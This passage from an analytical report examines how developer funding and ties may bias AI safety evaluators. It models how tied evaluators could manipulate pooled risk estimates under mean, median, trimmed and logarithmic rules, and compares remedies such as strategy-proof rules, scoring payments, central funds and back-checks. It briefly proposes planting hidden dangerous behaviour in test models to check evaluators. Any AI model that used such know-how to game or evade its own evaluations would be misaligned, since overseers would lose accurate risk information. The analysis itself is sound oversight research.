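This pattern became more pronounced after the Global Settlement. Rules that weaken one tie may thus allow another to grow, and a fee is much easier to prohibit than a hope of future employment. The reversal during the year also suggests that a tie does not always bias forecasts in the same direction, since what the subject of a forecast wants can depend on when the forecast appears.

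### The missing study of AI evaluators

A direct test for AI would be to give the same model to a group of evaluators, have the developer fund a random half, and compare the two halves' risk estimates. Nobody appears to have done this, or even to have compared the findings of funded and unfunded evaluators after the fact. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* provides some groundwork by tracing 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards (the documents developers publish about new models) to the organisations that ran and funded them. Developers ran 68 percent themselves. The outside evaluators are few, the same ones work for several developers, and some receive funding from a developer they help to evaluate. The rest of the money comes largely from a few recurring sources.

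With so few evaluators, an after-the-fact comparison would also be difficult, because one organisation's unusually strict methods could account for the whole difference between the funded and unfunded groups. METR's list of its evaluations, on the site of its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, is a possible starting point because it marks the ones done in partnership with a developer. But a partnership usually brings better access as well as closer ties, so the comparison would have the same problem as the bond ratings.

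The closest thing to a controlled comparison involves AI judges. *AURA-Eval* (2026) tests whether AI agents act safely, using a panel of three AI models to label the results. To check whether judges favour models from their own company, the researchers took 250 samples from each of four models that shared a company with a judge, and replaced that judge with one from DeepSeek. The original panels rated between 0.4 and 2 percentage points more of the behaviour as safe. All four differences favour the judge's own company, but none is statistically significant. Because only one of the three judges was replaced, that judge's bias could be larger than the difference between the panels. An AI judge also has no contract to lose, so the test concerns resemblance between models and provides little evidence about financial dependence.

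### What published reviews can show

Developers would have little reason to influence evaluators if evaluators' findings made no difference to them. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, by Casper, Singh and colleagues (2026) at the Belfer Center, a policy research centre at Harvard, looks for public evidence that companies respond to these findings. It covers 449 evaluation reports published by government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026, and identifies 1,120 separate findings. It classifies 211 of them as adverse, meaning that they pointed to what developers' own safety frameworks would count as a credible safety hazard in an identifiable model or company.

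Of the 211 adverse findings, 179 met the team's criteria for significant risk. For 154 of those 179, or 86 percent, the company made no specific and proportionate public response, such as a model change, a new safeguard or an access restriction that it attributed to the finding. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 findings in some form, but only one case involved binding action.

The Belfer figures count only the responses that companies have documented. A company may fix a problem without announcing it, or announce the fix without crediting the evaluator. Brundage and colleagues cite tests in which the British and American government institutes found safety problems before release, and the developers then addressed them. The 86 percent is therefore an upper limit on how often companies failed to respond, and the true figure could be much lower. The Belfer analysis also does not sort the findings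 by who paid the evaluator, so it cannot show whether dependence softened any of them.

Evidence from today's evaluations could understate the bias on a panel whose estimate decides a release. An adverse finding that leads to no binding action brings the developer some bad publicity at most, whereas the plants that Gujarat's auditors worked for could lose their electricity. If regulators gave a pooled estimate that kind of force, developers would have much more reason to press for low reports.

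The best-documented case of a dependent evaluator criticising a developer dates from May 2026, when METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. The report argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how its staff used the model, and METR objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and the way the survey framed them. The summary of the results also counted a missing answer as a no. More fundamentally, the argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating it completely.

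METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had only the report's evidence, but it agreed that the risk was very low because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release. METR's own tests indicated that the model could not do the work in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported it doing so. METR also published an updated review to match changes it expected Anthropic to make, but recommended that readers use the original.

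METR needed Anthropic's cooperation and had used its confidential material, but was still willing to say publicly that Anthropic's reasoning was poor. This is good evidence that dependence does not silence evaluators altogether. But a linear opinion pool would have included only METR's probability, which was very low, like Anthropic's, so the pooled estimate would have reflected none of the criticism. METR gives ordinary reasons for its figure, and nothing suggests that the figure was insincere. To find out whether dependence lowered it, we would need to know what the same reviewers would have said, with the same information, if they were never going to need Anthropic's cooperation again.

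More cases of this kind would not settle the matter, because developers influence which reviews take place and which are published. Kalkar and colleagues add that developers have reportedly limited evaluators' access to details of their models and demanded very short turnaround times, which could leave a serious problem undiscovered rather than unreported. Suppose evaluators carry out ten reviews and four are critical. If developers block publication of two of the critical ones, readers see eight reviews, of which 25 percent are critical instead of 40 percent. Every published review could be completely honest, and readers still could not tell from them that two were missing.

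### The Gujarat bias on a panel of five

The Gujarat trial is the best source for roughly estimating how much a bias of a known size would matter to the five evaluators, because its back-checks come close to measuring the truth. At control plants, 44.3 percent of readings were over the limit in the back-checks, compared with 15.5 percent in the auditors' reports. The auditors reported about 35 percent as many violations as the back-checks found.

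An auditor in Gujarat is in effect a panel of one. The auditor's report is the final figure, so a strategic auditor simply reports their target. One can therefore treat 35 percent as the ratio of target to belief, which corresponds to a t of 0.65 in the earlier model of ties. Applying it to AI evaluators takes some strong assumptions:

- A developer's hold on a tied evaluator is as strong as a Gujarat plant's hold on its auditor.
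- The whole gap in Gujarat was due to dependence, and none of it to auditors who skipped measurements to save money.
- A share of readings over a limit can stand in for a probability of harm, and the understatement is proportional, so that an evaluator who believes 8 percent aims for 2.8 percent and one who believes 0.5 percent aims for about 0.2.

The table shows the pooled estimate in two cases. In the first, tied evaluators report their lowered target and the others report their belief. In the second, all five play the strategic equilibrium.

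| Tied evaluators | Estimate if all report their target (percent) | Estimate if all are strategic (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9 | 8 |
| A, B, C and D | 2.1 | 8 |
| E | 1.9 | 3 |
| All five | 1.0 | 2.8 |

A tie to E alone lowers the average by one percentage point when everyone reports their target. With a release threshold of 2 percent, that would be enough to turn a refusal into a release. If everyone is strategic, the same tie lowers the average by five points.

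The first two assumptions probably overstate the bias. AI evaluators publish under their own names and care what other researchers think of them, and few would sell an evaluation at a loss. On the other hand, nobody can check an 8 percent chance of disaster the way an inspector could measure a plant's emissions again the following week. The drug trials suggest a much smaller effect. If a tie lowered the odds of harm in each report by 12 percent, the size of the exaggeration that Nejstgaard and colleagues found, the average with all five tied would be 2.6 percent instead of 1.0 percent.

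The bias also depended heavily on the arrangement. At Gujarat's treatment plants, auditors reported about 86 percent as many violations as the back-checks found. If the same ratio applied here, a tie to E would lower the average from 2.9 to 2.7 percent and ties to all five would lower it to 2.5, so the model would still fail the 2 percent test either way.

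## Pooling and payment rules that limit influence

A regulator who suspects that some evaluators depend on the developer can change the rule for pooling their reports, the way it pays them, or the process for choosing evaluators. The pooling rule is the easiest to change because a new one requires no money or new institution.

### One false report under four rules

Suppose C, who believes the risk is 2 percent, is fully tied to the developer and reports 0, while the other four report sincerely. The mean falls from 2.9 to 2.5 percent. The median falls from 2 to 1 percent, because B's report is now the middle one. A trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest reports and averages the rest, falls from 2 to 1.5 percent.

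The logarithmic pool is the most vulnerable to manipulation. The regulator converts each probability to odds by dividing it by one minus itself, takes the fifth root of the product of the five odds, and converts the result back to a probability. Sincere reports give 1.9 percent. A single report of 0 makes the product zero, so one evaluator can override the other four. If the regulator forbids 0, C can report 0.001 percent and lower the estimate to 0.4 percent. Every further tenfold cut in C's report divides the pooled odds by about 1.6. A minimum permitted report of 0.1 percent would keep the estimate just above 1 percent.

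The table also shows the results if C reports 99 percent, perhaps to help a rival company, and if E is the one who reports 0. All figures are percentages. For the logarithmic pool, the low report is 0.001 instead of 0.

| Rule | All sincere | C reports 0 | C reports 99 | E reports 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.9 | 2.5 | 22.3 | 1.3 |
| Median | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Trimmed mean | 2 | 1.5 | 4 | 1.2 |
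| Logarithmic pool | 1.9 | 0.4 | 9.6 | 0.3 |

The mean is the least affected by C's low report and the most affected by the high one, although the logarithmic pool is affected even more if C reports above about 99.99 percent, and it rises to 100 percent if C reports 100. The median barely changes in response to the high report, but it would change just as little if E had found a real vulnerability and believed the risk was 50 percent.

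The median also fails abruptly when many evaluators have ties to the developer. If A, B and C have such ties and all report 0, the median is 0, while the mean is still 2.2 percent. Three of the five evaluators can therefore hide the risk completely, even though the two who see the most danger are free to report it.

### Trimming when everyone is strategic

These figures assume that nobody else reacts. Trimming is thought to discourage exaggeration, because an extreme report may be dropped, and it is common in practice. Figure skating has dropped the highest and lowest scores before averaging, and the interest-rate benchmark LIBOR dropped the top and bottom quarters. In *Trimming Extreme Opinions in Preference Aggregation*, Louis, Núñez and Xefteris (2019) worked out how strategic participants behave under such rules and then tested that prediction.

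Nash equilibrium is of little use here. If all five evaluators report the same number, no one can change the trimmed mean alone, so any number at all can be an equilibrium. Louis and colleagues therefore look for a strong equilibrium, in which no group can change its reports together in a way that benefits all its members. They prove that one always exists when the panel has an odd number of members, and that its outcome is again a median of the targets and some phantom values. If the rule drops k reports at each end of a panel of n, the phantom values are

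(j − k)/(n − 2k), for j = 1, 2, …, n − 1

with anything below 0 counted as 0 and anything above 1 counted as 1. For a panel of five they are:

| Rule | Phantom values (percent) | Strategic estimate for A to E (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 20, 40, 60, 80 | 8 |
| Trimmed mean | 0, 33, 67, 100 | 3 |
| Median | 0, 0, 100, 100 | 2 |

Under the trimmed mean, A, B and C report 0 and E reports 100. The rule discards E's report and one of the zeros, and D reports 9 to bring the average of the remaining three reports to 3 percent. Everyone exaggerates as much as before, but E no longer decides the result. When all the targets are low, the strategic estimate is the second-highest target if the rule drops one report at each end, the third-highest if it drops two, and so on.

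Louis and colleagues also prove that more trimming always moves the strategic outcome towards the median target and away from the middle of the scale. A regulator who introduces trimming to stop exaggeration on a panel assessing a rare harm should therefore expect a lower estimate. This may be welcome if E is an alarmist but dangerous if E is right.

In their experiment, 135 students at the University of Cyprus voted in groups of five for a number from 1 to 100, with 45 students under each of the three rules. Each student had a preferred number and lost a point for every unit between it and the group's result. They knew one another's preferred numbers and could watch the votes change for at least 20 seconds before the round closed.

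Under the mean, the average result was 4.6 points from the predicted equilibrium and 8.5 points from the result sincere votes would have produced. Under the trimmed mean, these distances were 6.3 and 9.4. The results under these two rules were roughly a blend of 77 percent equilibrium and 23 percent sincere voting. Trimming barely made votes more honest, since they were on average 20.3 points from the student's preferred number under the mean and 19.5 under the trimmed mean, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Under the median, the distance fell to 12.5.

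Even under the median rule, the students who voted honestly were mostly those whose votes decided the result. Students with the middle preference voted within 2.8 points of it on average. Those with the most extreme preferences were still 18.6 points off, about as far as under the mean, possibly because they could rarely affect the result and had little reason to vote carefully. A's and E's individual reports might be similarly unreliable under a median rule. The experiment used positions chosen to make the three rules give different results, so it is better evidence of how people react to the rules than of how large the effects would be on a risk panel.

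### Rules that make sincerity the best strategy

If strategic evaluators would turn a trimmed mean into the second-highest target, a regulator could instead ask for sincere reports and use the second-highest one. Nobody could then gain by exaggerating, because an evaluator whose target is above the result could only lower it by misreporting, and one whose target is below the result could only raise it. The same argument applies to the highest report, the median, and a median with phantom values.

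Laraki and Varloot extend this to harms of different severity. Under their rule, each evaluator gives the probability that the damage will exceed each of several thresholds. The rule then combines the answers for each threshold using the same median formula, including its phantom values, that describes the linear pool in equilibrium. Laraki and Varloot prove that this is the only rule that is strategy-proof at every threshold and also proportional, meaning that if each evaluator is certain of some outcome, each outcome's probability equals the share of evaluators who chose it. The linear pool leads to the same formula because the plain mean is also proportional and strategic evaluators mostly report certainties.

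For example, suppose evaluators A to E also report the probability of catastrophic harm, and believe it is 0.1, 0.2, 1.5, 0.5 and 1 percent respectively. All their beliefs are below 20 percent, so the rule picks the highest at each threshold. The pooled estimate is 8 percent for serious harm or worse, which is E's figure, and 1.5 percent for catastrophe, which is C's. That leaves 6.5 percent for harm that is serious but not catastrophic. The pooled estimate for catastrophe can never exceed the one for serious harm or worse, because every evaluator gives catastrophe a probability no higher than serious harm or worse, and the medians keep that order.

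The regulator gets the same 8 percent estimate as from a linear pool in which every evaluator reports strategically, but from five sincere reports instead of one report of 40 percent and four of zero. The estimate also no longer depends on how skilled the evaluators are at strategic reporting. Under the linear pool, it is only 1.6 percent if the low evaluators exaggerate and E does not.

Many regulators would find it odd to let the most worried evaluator set the estimate. They could choose another rank, and Laraki and Varloot describe rules that use the same rank at every threshold, the most cautious of which takes the most worried expert's opinion. The second-highest report seems a reasonable compromise when understatement is the main fear. For the five evaluators, it gives 3 percent. A developer would need full ties to four of them to bring it to 0, and a lone alarmist could raise it only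 to 8 percent. The median gives 2 percent and protects better against alarmists, but full ties to three evaluators are enough to bring it to 0.

None of these rules corrects a bias that the evaluator already has. A strategy-proof rule gives evaluators a reason to report their targets, but a tie biases the target itself. A half-tied E has a target of 4 percent and will report 4 percent, which is sincere in the technical sense. Laraki and Varloot's rule will then return 4 instead of 8. E's tie would not change the median, since 4 is still above 2, but if C were equally tied, C's target would fall to 1 percent and the median would fall too. Laraki and Varloot cite conflicts of interest on the advisory committees of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as a reason to want such rules. A strategy-proof rule would stop a committee member from overstating an opinion to get their way, but it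 would not remove a drug company's influence on which outcome the member prefers.

### Several kinds of harm

Taking a separate median at each threshold works because thresholds are ordered. Cyberattacks, biological attacks and loss of control have no such order, so taking a separate median for each can produce contradictory probabilities. On the panel of five specialists who each assign 2 percent to a different disaster and 0 to the others, the median probability of each disaster is 0, but the median probability that at least one will happen is 2 percent.

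Dietrich and List (2023), in *The impossibility of non-manipulable probability aggregation*, prove that no clever design can fully avoid the difficulty. They call a rule manipulable if someone can ever move the pooled probability of some proposition towards their own by misreporting. Once the panel assigns probabilities to more than one proposition and its negation, no rule can meet all three of these conditions:

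- Nobody can manipulate it.
- When all members report the same probabilities, the rule returns them.
- No single member always dictates the result.

If no one can manipulate a pooling rule, the pooled probability of a proposition can depend only on what people report about that proposition. Otherwise someone could shift it by changing their answer to a different question. By a theorem from the early 1980s, the only rules with this property that also respect agreement are weighted averages, also called linear opinion pools. But anyone with a weight between 0 and 1 can manipulate a weighted average, so one person must have all the weight.

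The theorem does not apply to a single yes-or-no question, where the median meets all three conditions on a panel with an odd number of members. A regulator can therefore still use a strategy-proof rule for the overall probability of serious harm. The theorem is also consistent with Laraki and Varloot, whose rule is strategy-proof only for the probabilities at the thresholds. In the example with catastrophic harm, E believes the chance of serious but not catastrophic harm is 7 percent, and the pool gives 6.5 percent. E could raise the pooled figure to 7 percent by reporting 8.5 percent for serious harm or worse, but the pooled figure for serious harm or worse would then be further from what E believes.

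A partial solution is for the regulator to choose a few basic questions, take the median answer to each, and calculate everything else from those medians, treating the questions as independent. If the median chance of a serious cyberattack is 2 percent and that of a serious biological attack is 1 percent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98 × 0.99, or 2.98 percent. An evaluator who cares about each basic figure separately can't gain by misreporting it, but one who cares mainly about the total can still distort the basic figures to change it. The independence assumption may also be wrong, since the same jailbreak might enable both attacks.

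Dietrich and List distinguish an opportunity to manipulate from an actual attempt, which requires information about the other participants, some calculation, and the will to do it. They hope that prior discussion and the risk to one's reputation will discourage attempts. These deterrents are weaker for evaluators with a contract at stake. The theorem also concerns only people who pull the estimate towards their own beliefs.

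A regulator could also accept that evaluators will report strategically and design a game whose only equilibrium result is the intended pooled estimate. Chambers and colleagues prove that, for such a game to work whatever the evaluators' beliefs, the pooling rule must satisfy recursive invariance, which means that its estimate doesn't change when everyone's belief moves part of the way towards it. With three or more evaluators, recursive invariance is also sufficient if the rule satisfies No Veto Power.

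The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to everyone's beliefs, meets both conditions for an odd number of evaluators. For the panel of specialists, it gives each disaster 0.4 percent and the total 2 percent, compared with 9.3 percent in the linear pool's equilibrium. But Dietrich and List's theorem implies that evaluators could manipulate the result if a planner simply collected their reports and computed the geometric median. In the game that Chambers and colleagues construct, every evaluator has to announce the beliefs of the whole panel. If all but one agree, the planner accepts the dissenter's version only if it would not benefit the dissenter, judged by the belief the others attributed to them. When disagreement is wider, the winner of a number game decides. A safety regulator seems unlikely to run this game, which also requires evaluators to know one another's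 beliefs. It is still unknown whether any attractive strategy-proof rule exists for more than two outcomes in Chambers and colleagues' model.

### Paying for accuracy

Since pooling rules take targets as they find them, a regulator might try to change the targets with money. A proper scoring rule is a payment formula that gives forecasters their highest expected payment when they report what they believe. One of the simplest pays

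£100,000 × (1 − (r − y)²)

where r is the report and y is 1 if the harm happens and 0 if it does not. With a belief of 8 percent, E expects £92,640 from reporting 8 percent and £92,000 from reporting 0. Any other report also costs E something. In general the expected loss is £100,000 times the square of the distance between report and belief.

But these losses are small when probabilities are low. E loses only £640 by reporting a risk of 0, so a developer who offers £1,000 for that report outbids the regulator. The £100,000 in the formula would have to rise to £12.5 million before honesty paid for the evaluator who stood to lose £80,000 on average by alarming a client.

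A logarithmic score penalises extreme confidence much more. If E's payment changes by £100,000 times the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happens, reporting 0.001 percent instead of 8 costs E about £64,000 in expectation. But reporting 1 percent costs only about £9,900, and 1 percent is low enough for most developers. Almost all of the penalty also applies only if the harm occurs. An evaluator who had reported 0.001 percent would then owe over £1.1 million, but the disaster might have left nobody able to collect it. An evaluator who expects never to pay does best by reporting as close to 0 as the rules allow, even without a bribe. Laraki and Varloot leave payments out of their model because the events they consider may be catastrophic or far in the future.

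Prizes for the best forecaster create a different distortion. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) studies contests in which each forecaster receives a quadratic score on every event and only the highest total wins. Suppose one forecaster knows that each event has a 90 percent chance of going a particular way, and the others know nothing and say 50 percent. The expert is far ahead on average and can lose only through bad luck. If the others are roughly honest, the expert wins more often by reporting 70 percent than by reporting anything very close to 90, because the safer forecast makes the score less variable. Monroe and colleagues prove that this remains true however many events there are, although many people had assumed that enough events would make such contests reward honesty. They also show that two rivals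 will be nearly honest if each is uncertain enough about the other and about the events. A regulator would do better to pay every evaluator by their own score than to give a prize only to the top scorer.

Betting can pay for accuracy without a subsidy. Freeman and Pennock prove that, except when bets are very lopsided, parimutuel betting through automatic agents is the only system with six useful properties: the organiser neither gains nor loses money, honest participants never expect a loss, no profitable side bets remain, payouts do not depend on who the bettors are, nobody gains by splitting into several accounts, and nobody would prefer another bettor's position. No system can have the first three properties and also ensure that nobody gains by misreporting. In their simulations, about 10 percent of bettors could gain by misreporting with ten bettors, and under 2 percent with fifty.

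Those results concern people who want to win their bets. Suppose the five evaluators each bet £1,000 and the developer wants a low price. Honest bets produce a price of 8 percent for harm, at which E expects to break even. If E puts everything on "no harm", the price falls to 3 percent and E expects to lose about £52, which a developer could easily cover. In an open market, outsiders who shared E's real belief would bet on harm at 3 percent and push the price back up, but when a panel has access to confidential evidence, few outsiders are informed enough to do this.

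### What a regulator can score

A scoring rule works better on questions that resolve soon and have odds closer to even. Before a release, evaluators could forecast whether an independent team will get past the model's safeguards within 40 hours, or whether the model will complete a particular hacking task. After the release, they could forecast how many incidents of a certain type the developer will report in six months. If the true chance is 60 percent and an evaluator with ties to the developer keeps reporting 30, around 16 such questions should be enough to favour an honest evaluator who reports 60 by twenty to one.

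Kalkar and colleagues suggest testing evaluators' skill by mixing simulated cases into their routine work without telling them which cases are tests. For AI, the test body could plant a hidden dangerous behaviour in a model, have several evaluators assess it, and score their reports against the known answer. An evaluator who softens findings for clients would risk doing so on a test case, where the test body could detect it. However, realistic test models would be expensive to build, and evaluators who know a developer's real models well might recognise a fake.

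Good scores on such questions do not show that an evaluator has reported the final probability of catastrophe honestly. A tied evaluator could answer honestly where someone will check and shade only the estimates that no one can check. The regulator can limit this by asking for a separate estimate of each step and calculating the total itself, as the ransomware researchers did with their experts. If checked evidence settles how often safeguards fail, an evaluator can lower the total only through its estimates for the remaining steps, such as how many people would attempt an attack.

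### Who pays, who chooses and who checks

Central funding addresses evaluators' incentive to please a developer in the hope of another contract. Kalkar and colleagues propose that the law make AI companies pay into a common fund, whose administrator would assign and pay the evaluators. Evaluators would be paid for completing stages of the work, with no extra for a favourable result or for finding more failures. American companies already pay compulsory fees to the body that oversees their auditors, and drug companies have helped pay for the FDA's reviews since 1992. A voluntary fund is easier to set up but weaker. For example, Meta put $130 million into a trust for the board that reviews its decisions on users' posts, but the board still relies on Meta to top up the trust.

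The drawbacks are that this requires new legislation, someone has to set the fees, and companies or politicians could try to capture the administrator. Most of the necessary bodies do not exist yet. Brundage and colleagues list other possible payers, including insurers and businesses that use AI in high-stakes work, but recommend none of them because there is so little evidence. They like insurers' interest in accurate estimates. But that interest is limited, because an insurer loses nothing more once the damage exceeds what its policy covers.

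Money from a fund would also change little for an evaluator such as METR, which already takes no money from AI companies but needs their cooperation. For evaluators in that position, the more relevant proposal by Kalkar and colleagues is to give them a legal right to the information they need and let them report insufficient evidence as a finding. A developer could then no longer get a pass by withholding information. The proposal would also increase the risk of leaks and probably lead to many disputes about what information is necessary.

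Random assignment prevents the developer from picking evaluators who believe the risk is low, a selection that no pooling rule can offset. Suppose ten evaluators are qualified, two with each of the beliefs held by A to E. If the developer picks the five least worried, the mean and the median are both 1 percent, and the highest report is only 2 percent. However, random assignment may send a biologist to assess hacking skills, and new evaluators need time to learn a developer's systems. Kalkar and colleagues would therefore match evaluators to the task first and rotate among those who qualify. Developers could object to an evaluator only because of a documented conflict or a lack of qualifications. Because the field has so few evaluators, the same ones would soon return to a developer, so they would still have some reason to stay on good terms with it.

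Back-checks address false or careless evidence. They were part of the package that made Gujarat's pollution auditors more truthful, although the trial could not isolate their effect. Kalkar and colleagues want reviews of randomly chosen work and a protected reserve for repeat evaluations that neither the funders nor the original evaluator could block. The size of the penalty matters as much as the number of checks. If one evaluation in five is checked and the checks always detect softened findings, deterring an evaluator who would gain £80,000 by softening a finding requires a penalty of at least £400,000, equal to two years of a £200,000-a-year contract. If checks catch only half the softened findings, the penalty has to be twice as large. Each check also costs roughly as much as another evaluation and takes up more of the developer's time. Repeating a test does not measure the probability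 of catastrophe, so an evaluator could still report accurate results and draw too mild a conclusion from them.

Publishing each evaluator's report next to the pooled estimate would preserve information that the average loses. Readers could see that the panel's 2.9 percent falls to 1.6 without E and rises to 3.5 without A, and could ask E for the reasons. They could also apply the median or another pooling rule. Evaluators would have to defend their figures in public, which makes a report of 0 awkward for someone whose own test results look alarming. But named reports also show the developer which evaluators to avoid next time, and may tempt worried evaluators to move towards the consensus. Publication should at least wait until all reports are final. Naming the evaluators makes most sense when the developer no longer chooses or pays them.

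Someone other than the developer also has to set the weights and the number of panel seats. Otherwise a developer could keep E on the panel but give its report almost no weight. Laraki and Varloot's conditions for a weighted panel are a useful test. The result should not change when evaluators with identical reports shift weight among themselves, and no evaluator should get closer to their preferred estimate by having less weight. A regulator might also limit the combined weight of evaluators who share a major funder, since their targets may move together. This would reduce the effect of a shared bias but also penalise independent thinkers who happen to have the same donor. The regulator has preferences too, and could favour evaluators who usually agree with it. Fixing the weights, the pooling rule and the selection method before anyone knows which model will be assessed would make that harder,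 but would leave less flexibility when a new model needs expertise that nobody foresaw.
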